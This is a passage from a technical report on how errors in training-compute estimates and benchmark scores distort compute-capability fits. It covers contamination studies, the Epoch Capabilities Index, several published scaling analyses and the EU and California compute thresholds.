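The two kinds of noise affect a compute–capability fit differently. If every model answers the same questions, an easy selection raises all the scores and mostly shifts the intercept. This no longer holds when a fit mixes scores from different versions of a benchmark. Prediction noise moves each model's score separately, so it scatters the points, but a tester who can afford enough repeated runs can average it away.

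Differences in how testers run a benchmark are harder to treat as random. The prompt, the time limit, the tools and the rule for extracting an answer all affect the score. Wang cites 2026 studies by Romanou and colleagues, Haase and colleagues, and Messing that break the variation down further, into sources such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. Tools probably matter most for tasks with many steps. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI warns that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade may beat one tested before it for reasons unrelated to training compute.

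Newer models usually get better scaffolds first, so this error grows with release date. Epoch AI uses a consistent set-up for each benchmark it runs itself, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that results from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may report only favourable scores. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favourable.

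### Fresh questions for an old test

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The cleanest way to measure its effect is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

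Human writers produced all 2,108 initial problems for the new test, GSM1k, each with a requested number of solution steps so that the mix would match GSM8k's. A second group solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers disagreed. After a further quality check and some trimming to match the size of GSM8k's answers, 1,205 problems remained, which the researchers kept private.

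If the new problems were harder, scores would fall without any contamination, so Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways how closely GSM1k matched GSM8k. They showed people four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, this second check could have missed a new test that was about a tenth harder. But Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which suggests that those problems were, if anything, a little easier.

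Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k. For models scoring around 80%, sampling error could produce a gap of about 3 points between two tests of this size, so it does not explain the largest drops. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at nearly every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems also tended to drop further, as partial memorisation would predict, but the squared rank correlation was 0.36, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Contaminated models could still do the maths. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

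The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or that the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. They preferred the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The ceiling on scores must also have contributed, since a model that can already solve 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points from memorizing them.

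This pattern would flatten a compute–capability fit. If contamination adds 6 points to the scores of models trained with 10²³ FLOP and nothing to those of models trained with 10²⁵, it reduces the slope by 3 points per order of magnitude. In this experiment, contamination mostly inflated the scores of smaller models, whereas the common worry is that it exaggerates the benefits of scale.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

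By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that contamination left frontier models' scores largely unaffected. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model has to change the code to fix a real reported problem, and tests check the change. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after people had screened the tasks, and it became a standard part of model launches. In February 2026, OpenAI called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

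The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a model could legitimately score at most 84%, only about 3 points above the best score. The true maximum is uncertain because some correct solutions may pass a flawed test by luck and because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that models usually passed.

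OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a detail missing from the task description, a model that remembers the original programmer's solution can pass, while one that works out its own correct solution may fail. Near the ceiling, a higher score can therefore reflect better memory of the answers.

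Evidence that models were exposed to test material does not show how many points the exposure added to their scores. Measuring that would require a software benchmark similar to GSM1k, with new tasks matched to the old ones, and writing 500 realistic software tasks costs far more than writing school maths problems. OpenAI's finding therefore refutes the idea that frontier developers keep test material out of their training data, but it does not establish that their scores are badly inflated.

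Changing benchmarks did not solve the problem either. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In the October 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more benchmarks lacked enough published information for a verdict.

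### Training on the test task

Developers can screen their training data for copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks, written for models that work through a computer's command line, with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checked for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. Such a check covers only the new tasks, so it cannot find test questions in the model's pre-training data.

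A model trained on hundreds of command-line tasks will do better on a command-line benchmark even if none of those tasks appear in it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading when some developers have done more of it than others.

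Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned old and new models on the same test-relevant data before evaluating them. Without this step, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pre-training compute, which looks like algorithmic progress. After fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same scaling law, so the newer models' apparent advantage had come from earlier training on this kind of data.

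Small models had seemed to do no better than chance on MMLU until compute passed a certain level, when scores jumped suddenly, a pattern researchers call emergent abilities. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the jumps largely vanished. A likely reason is that small models knew some of the answers but had not learned to handle the multiple-choice format.

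In a fit with compute and release date, the date term includes the effect of unequal practice on the test task. If such practice accounts for 2 of the 5 points a year in the running example, algorithmic progress is 2.0-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

Whether to subtract those points depends on what the vertical axis is supposed to measure. Learning the format of a multiple-choice exam is of little use to anyone, so it makes sense to remove its effect from MMLU scores. But a lot of practice at repairing software does make a model better at repairing software, and someone worried about what models can do would want to count that improvement. Giving an old model the same practice shows what it could have done, which is the right way to compare the efficiency of pre-training but not the abilities of the models that people actually used.

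The result is a limited guide to current models because it comes from an earlier generation and from tests with short answers. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning on tasks like those in coding and maths benchmarks, so unequal practice has probably become more important. Correcting for it with the method that worked on open models requires fine-tuning each model, which outsiders can rarely do with closed frontier models.

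### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its intervals

A capability index reduces many of these errors by averaging, and it has its own error bars. In their original study, Ho and colleagues set each error bar by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the overall fit to the benchmark scores became 5% worse. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it does not give the probability that the true value lies within it.

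In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian model for the ECI. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The S-shaped curve linking capability to scores stayed the same. The new method starts by treating all capabilities within a wide range as equally plausible, then gives more weight to the combinations of capability, difficulty and steepness that best explain the scores. The published figure for each AI model is the average of the resulting distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

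Each benchmark also has its own noise level, σ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ at

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

This has the same form as sampling error, and the two are equal when σ = 1 / (2√n). For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, sampling error alone would make σ about 0.036. Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark is about 0.1, which is the sampling error of a 25-question test. A value this large is a sensible start because scores also vary with the test set-up and with each model's strengths and weaknesses, and the data can still move σ away from it.

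The change made direct comparisons between models possible. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores hardly changed, moving by about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

The intervals are narrow compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best reasoning models have been improving by 14 points a year, so the whole interval covers less than three months of progress. If the interval describes the error correctly, the standard deviation is about 1 point, which would lower R² in the wide sample only from 0.80 to 0.79. The strongest models can have wider intervals. Before the switch, Epoch AI put Gemini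 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The range extends further above the estimate than below it, probably because scores near the maximum on many benchmarks give little evidence of how much better the model might be.

The distribution that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores does not allow exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. The calculation depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, which is −6.9 for 99.9% and −9.2 for 99.99%, so recording perfect scores as 99.99% would raise a model's estimated capability more. Benchmarks of ordinary length have too few questions to show which value is better. For example, a model with a true success rate of 99.5% would get all 198 questions on GPQA Diamond right 37% of the time. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this objection within two weeks of the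 change. Epoch AI limits the influence of perfect scores by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but a model that qualifies keeps its perfect scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty interval because their scores are fixed to set the scale. Any error in the gap between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If the benchmarks overstated that gap by 10%, every other gap would come out about 9% too small, and so would a slope fitted against compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress would not change, because they divide one slope by another and the error cancels.

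Scores also change after publication as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave early scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By 23 October Fable 5.1 was at 166, and by 11 November Astra was at 169. The change of method came between those last two dates, but it typically moved scores by only 1 point, which would not explain all of Astra's rise. Researchers who fit a line to the index should record the date they downloaded it.

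### What pooling leaves in

Averaging over many benchmarks removes only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each benchmark's result for a model has its own error, with a standard deviation of 4 index points, plus an error shared by all the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Disagreement between the benchmarks shows the size of the first error but not the second.

| Benchmarks pooled | Error visible from disagreement | Actual error |
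|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

With 41 benchmarks, an interval based on disagreement would be less than a third as wide as it should be. The Bayesian model has the same limitation because it treats scores on different benchmarks as separate evidence about a model's capability.

Contamination can produce an error shared by many benchmarks. A developer that fails to filter out one public collection of code and exam questions may contaminate dozens of benchmarks and inflate the model's scores on all of them. Training on the test task can have the same effect if a developer trains its model for every well-known type of benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index has this problem and will overrate some models.

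A single number also hides real differences between models. Lee puts Astra at 170 on maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1, which was behind Astra overall, scores 167 on software engineering. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores is almost twice the width of o3's interval. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in 2025. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. An index with more coding tests would have placed Anthropic's models higher, and no interval calculated from one selection of benchmarks includes the effect of choosing different ones.

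Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed ones. This would matter for a compute–capability fit, because open models supply most of its well-documented points and tend to have less compute. In the earlier example, open and closed models formed clusters 20 points and two orders of magnitude apart, and the true slope was 10. If benchmark training adds 3 points to the open models, the gap shrinks to 17 points and the slope to 8.5. If trackers also overestimate the closed models' compute fourfold, the slope falls to 6.5. The index's intervals would not reflect this error, and adding more benchmarks would not reveal it.

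## What published compute–capability fits found and how they handled the error

Across published fits, models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The slopes and amounts of scatter differ greatly, largely because the fits use different models and different compute figures.

### Fits within one family

Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate line to each family of open models and obtained R² values above 0.9. Their capability score is a weighted average of standard benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for nearly 80% of that variation.

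Errors in compute estimates have little effect on this design. An error shared by a whole family changes only that family's intercept, and errors in single models matter little because sizes within a family differ so much. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens, so a random error of 10% in each model's compute estimate would still leave a reliability ratio of 0.99.

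To make predictions across model families, Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with the capability score itself as the measure of scale, and related that score to performance on harder tasks. They could then include GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has never published, and predicted its performance on multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Errors in compute estimates cannot affect such a prediction, but the fit does not show how much compute a capability requires.

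Ruan and colleagues describe an earlier study by David Owen as fitting compute curves to public models from different families despite their different efficiencies. Ho and colleagues cite it for the finding that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of a benchmark's S-shaped curve. Errors in compute are also hard to detect on this flat early part, because changing a model's compute estimate by a factor of three barely changes its expected score. A fit can therefore match the scores closely while giving almost no information about where the curve rises.

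### A compute exponent that was too small

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured how fast training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They collected over 400 language models, of which about 231 had the necessary data, and used each model's loss on standard texts as the measure of performance. Their main equation has separate terms for parameters N and training data D:

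loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Both terms also shrink with later publication dates, to represent better algorithms. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

They also tried a version that replaced N and D with a single compute term, 6ND. Its estimated compute exponent was 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012), which means that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by less than 1%. The fit therefore implied that nearly all progress came from algorithms, with halving times of one to five months.

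Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to the form of the equation. Parameters and data complement each other, but a compute-only equation predicts the same performance for a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Real models are less extreme, but the ratio of parameters to training tokens in the sample still varies by more than five orders of magnitude. They also show that a sum of two terms falls more slowly than a single term with the same exponent, which lowers the exponent fitted in the compute-only equation.

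Attenuation also shrinks slopes, so it could in principle have contributed. The paper puts the main model's compute exponent at about 0.05, but its coefficients of 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data imply about 0.027 if both grow at the same rate. Attenuation alone would need a reliability ratio of 0.15 to reduce 0.027 to 0.004. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. With that spread, a ratio of 0.15 would require the 90% interval for a typical compute figure to extend a factor of 400 either way. If the publication date explains 70% of the variance in compute, as in the earlier example, a factor of 27 would be enough, but that is still far too large for models with published parameter and token counts.

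The predictions are stronger evidence against attenuation. On models left out of the fit, the compute-only version had a mean squared error of 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for the versions that kept N and D separate, although all of them used the same recorded values. In a linear fit, an attenuated line still best predicts scores from the recorded values, so attenuation should not ruin predictions for similar models. The authors' explanation therefore looks right.

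The remaining error is less random. Ho and colleagues defined D as the size of the dataset, so the recorded compute for a model that made 40 passes through its data is one-fortieth of the true value. If the smallest models made 40 passes and the largest made one, the recorded range of 4.4 orders of magnitude would correspond to a true range of 2.8. That would lower the slope by about a third, much less than the observed drop.

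The main estimate could also be attenuated, and its error bars do not account for this because they come from resampling the models with the same recorded figures each time. If random error lowered both exponents by a tenth, the true halving time would be at least 9.3 months instead of 8.4, a small change compared with the published interval.

Besiroglu and colleagues discussed attenuation directly, and it threatened their conclusion less. They estimated compute for 151 computer vision models from the papers describing them, then related it to how far each model improved on earlier ones. In their pooled fit without a trend, a 1% increase in compute was associated with a 0.145% faster rate of improvement. If the compute estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, correcting for attenuation would raise that figure to 0.148%, or to 0.157% if year effects absorbed 70% of the variation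 in compute. Either correction would slightly strengthen their conclusion that AI research depends heavily on computing equipment.

### A slope from three Llama families

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues avoided estimating the compute slope and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same mixed sample. Compute and algorithms had improved together, so a pooled fit could easily credit one with the other's effect. They put 179 models on a common capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and then used the equation

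capability = k × ln(C) + b

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimated k from three families of four models each, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and applied the average to all the other models. They then measured how quickly b rose among the most capable models.

The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 capability units, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimates differed considerably among the three families.

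| Family used for the slope | Capability gain per tenfold compute | Yearly efficiency gain at the capability frontier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope for LLaMA 3.1, and they trust it less than the others. Attenuation is an unlikely cause, because Meta published the inputs to the compute figures. The figures for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models would need 90% intervals of about a factor of five either way to lower the slope from the average of the other two families to 0.28. With only four models per family, unusual training choices for one or two of them could change the slope considerably.

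Using Llama slopes keeps most of the random error in closed models' compute out of k, but that error still enters b. If trackers' estimates drifted to four times too high over two years, as in the earlier example, the true efficiency gain would be 12-fold a year instead of sixfold. The published intervals do not account for such a drift, because they are calculated from the scatter of b around its trend.

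Ho and colleagues also measured progress among the models with the highest b at each date and got about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. If the errors stayed the same size over time, the selection bias described earlier would mainly raise the level of b, not its growth. But disclosure has declined, so the errors have probably grown, which may explain part of the difference between sixfold and ninefold.

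They sensibly dropped distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute figure for the final training run omits the larger model's compute.

### The best models at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good later training. Their data covered about 5,000 existing open models and 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the 98th percentile of scores, rather than the average, as an S-shaped function of log compute. The method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

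They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because single results can be misleading. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best model from the same base scored 36%.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult maths problems. Curves fitted to one period fit the next fairly well. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The MATH Level 5 curve kept rising over time.

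Zhang and colleagues treat their compute estimates as exact. Classical error would flatten the 98th-percentile curve, as it does an average line, but it would also raise the curve, because some strong models would be recorded with less compute than they used. In the wide sample used earlier, with Likely-sized errors, the estimated 98th percentile would be 4.5 points too high at average compute. It would remain too high up to 1.7 orders of magnitude above average compute, and someone using the curve to plan a training run would usually expect too much from a given amount of compute.

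Errors this large are unlikely for most of the open models in the study. A more serious concern is that thousands of the models are modified versions of a few base models and take their compute figures from them. Llama 3 8B accounts for 633 leaderboard entries over the four periods, and a mistake in its compute would put the same error in all 633 entries. The large sample therefore reduces the effect of errors in compute much less than it reduces the effect of noise in scores.

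For closed frontier models, Zhang and colleagues used only those with known compute. They found that scores rose clearly with compute on the science test GPQA Diamond but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME maths competition. Developers rarely publish compute totals for such models, so many of the "known" figures must be trackers' estimates. If any of those estimates came from benchmark scores, they would make the GPQA curve look better than it is.

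### Testing for a "secret sauce"

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes differences in MMLU-Pro scores among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. The fit explains 53% of the variance in log-odds. Compute accounts for 32% of the total variance, the developer for 14%, and shared progress for the rest of the explained variance. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Over the period, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

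The study finds that compute dominates at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, and the study attributes more than the entire gain to compute. That attribution depends on a GPT-4.5 compute figure of 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6) from Alan Thompson's LifeArchitect site. The figure is about 15 times the estimate from satellite images and training time, and 62 times the figure on Epoch AI's list. Changing only this figure, with the study's slope kept fixed, gives very different results.

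| Source of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Gain from compute, in log-odds | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 115% |
| Epoch AI, from hardware | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 330-fold | 2.0 | 78% |
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 81-fold | 1.5 | 59% |

Compute is still the largest factor in every row, but with either Epoch AI figure it no longer accounts for the whole gain.

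The study describes the LifeArchitect figures as very uncertain and repeats its analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the top model, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a 1.8 gain in log-odds. (The study's table lists a gain of 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.) However, the study puts DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6ND rule applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, and with that count and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With this lower value, compute rises only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B and explains about a quarter of the gain, so the check does not support the claim that scale dominates.

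Counting rules also affect the results for small models. The study reports that the compute needed for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers. The comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by pruning a trained model with 15 billion parameters, and the recorded figure covers only about 100 billion tokens of further training. If the larger model was trained on even 2 trillion tokens, its training took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 10^23.1 FLOP of the model at the start of the comparison. The 50-fold fall is a fair measure of the compute needed to make a small model when a large one already exists, but it does not show that a developer could reach that score from scratch with a fiftieth of the compute.

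Microsoft has the largest efficiency advantage of the ten major developers that the text quantifies, at 60 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data, and 6ND leaves out any compute used to produce that data. The estimate for DeepSeek is probably too low, because using total parameters makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it is.

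The efficiency estimates for the closed developers are too imprecise to rank them. OpenAI's models are estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as those of small developers, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.2 to roughly 550 times, and that interval doesn't account for error in the compute figures.

Among major developers, the compute slope also differs by scale, at 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above. The study's split cannot show whether extra compute brings less improvement at large scale or the drop is a false plateau of the kind described earlier, which is possible because the upper half contains the closed models. To explain the whole drop, error would have to make up 57% of the variation in recorded compute that remains after the developer and period terms. That is a large share, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3 both appear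 to be more than ten times too high, and both models are at the high-compute end of the plot.

### Models without a compute figure

Every study here leaves out models because information is missing. This biases the slope if models with unusually high scores for their compute are more likely to be missing, but not if whether a model is missing depends only on its compute. In the wide sample with a true slope of 10, leaving out the highest-scoring fifth of models lowers the fitted slope to 8.7, even with perfect compute figures for the rest.

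The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter. They tried counting repeated passes through the data, but did not know the number of passes for about 90 models. Dropping those models gave a median halving time of 3.5 months (95% interval 1.4 to 20.9), while keeping them and assuming one pass gave 9.1 months (4.8 to 16.9). The intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be partly chance.

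Reasoning models are another common omission. The "secret sauce" study excluded ten of them, including o1, because it lacked data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them back made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although compute remained the largest factor.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict for catch-up algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already reached. Suppose a closed model first reaches some score in January 2023. An open model matches it a year later with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another does so in January 2025 with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The open models alone show an eightfold fall in one year. If the closed model used 10²⁵ FLOP, the fall was 20-fold over two years, or about 4.5-fold a year, so leaving that model out overstates progress. If it used 10²⁶ FLOP, the fall was about 14-fold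 a year, and leaving it out understates progress. The bias changes direction at 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a researcher who doesn't know the closed model's compute cannot tell whether progress is overstated or understated.

Models can also be missing from the end of the series. If a closed developer has matched the old score with a small model whose training compute is unknown, the record may omit the most efficient example and understate progress. Filling the gaps with guesses, as the "secret sauce" study did, keeps important models in the sample but can introduce errors as large as the one for GPT-4.5. A sensitivity analysis with a wide range for each missing figure is safer.

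### Measurement error or real efficiency

A weak correlation across developers could mean that the compute figures are inaccurate, or that some developers get more capability from the same compute. The second explanation is more likely for open models, because the model families that Ruan and colleagues compared differ in efficiency even though their parameter and token counts are public.

By a rough calculation from the "secret sauce" study's figures, compute error could explain a substantial part of the scatter, but probably less than half. After accounting for developer and release period, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on the log scale, their standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude. Errors of the size implied by a Confident label would account for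 about 21% of that variance. The share rises to about 46% if the 16 models with LifeArchitect figures all belong to major developers and deserve a Speculative label.

Comparing benchmarks is a second check, because an error in a model's compute estimate is the same on every benchmark. The gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold on MATH Level 5 and 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. The two samples are nearly the same size and use the same compute figures. If they contain mostly the same models, at least half the variance in efficiency on MATH Level 5 must come from something other than compute error, such as targeted training or noise in the scores.

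The same reasoning applies to Zhang and colleagues' frontier plots. Inaccurate compute figures would add noise to the fits for GPQA Diamond as well as the maths tests, so they cannot be the only reason compute predicts scores on GPQA Diamond but not on the maths tests. Ceilings on the maths scores and reinforcement learning on maths problems are plausible additional causes.

Modified versions of one base model share the same pre-training compute, so errors in that figure cannot cause any of the spread in their scores. A researcher could measure this spread for the hundreds of models built on Llama 3 8B and compare it with the spread across base models of similar recorded compute. The extra spread across base models would set an upper limit on the effect of compute error. This method would work only for open models and would not separate compute error from real differences in pre-training.

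Fine-tuning every model on the same data, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, helps separate compute error from real differences in training as explanations for the scatter. It removes some of those differences but leaves every compute figure unchanged. If the scatter shrinks, as the gap between old and new models did in their experiment, compute error did not cause the part that disappeared.

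Neither method works for closed models without the developers' help. Researchers could still group those models by confidence label and fit a slope to each group over the same range of compute. Attenuation should make the slopes flatter in groups whose labels indicate wider error ranges. Real differences in efficiency should not follow the labels unless secretive developers also train differently. That exception is serious because the most secretive developers include some of the most capable.

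Better compute figures would show more directly whether a model is below the line because a tracker overestimated its compute or because its training was inefficient. Correcting the figure would move the model towards the line only in the first case. In the "secret sauce" study, GPT-4.5 appears inefficient for an OpenAI model, and model-specific effects reduce its gain over Llama 2 70B by 1.3 log-odds. Replacing the LifeArchitect compute figure with the hardware estimate, without changing the rest of the fit, lowers that penalty to about 0.4. Using the figure from Epoch AI's list removes it.

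## Deciding whether a model crosses a compute threshold

Whether California's frontier AI law covers GPT-4.5 would depend on which compute estimate is used. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The LifeArchitect figure and the hardware estimate are above that threshold, while the figure on Epoch AI's list is below it. Officials who work with a compute threshold have to decide whether it covers a particular model. They also want to know how many models it would cover and where to set it. Error in compute estimates affects each of these questions differently.

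### What the laws count

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

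The detailed rules settle some points that Epoch AI leaves open. A provider that generates private synthetic data must count the operations used to generate it, including those for text it later discards. The provider may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a larger parent model used for distillation, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. Every operation counts as one regardless of number format, which is also Epoch AI's convention.

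These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which were generated by a model with 400 billion parameters. The 6ND rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so if the developer keeps every generated token, the synthetic data add 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 4.6 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the larger model has to generate 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 1.9 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the threshold. In that case, an outsider who knew only the smaller model's exact parameter and token counts would underestimate the legal total by a factor of six.

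California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore cannot restart the count with each release built on the same base model. The EU guidelines have a similar effect because they treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. However, California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the model in the example might count as 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations in California and 1.9 × 10²⁵ in the EU.

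### The developer's own estimate

A developer has records of its chips, hours and tokens, but it may have to estimate its compute before the run is over. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider has to track compute throughout the model's life, in case later training raises the total above the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

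Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. For example, a report of 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. With this margin, only estimates between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leave doubt about whether a model crosses the EU threshold.

Within that band the guidelines are less clear. A provider compares its estimate, not the top of the margin, with the threshold. But the Commission also writes that a provider may have to notify early if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which could describe an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had asked for more clarity on how certain a provider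 must be.

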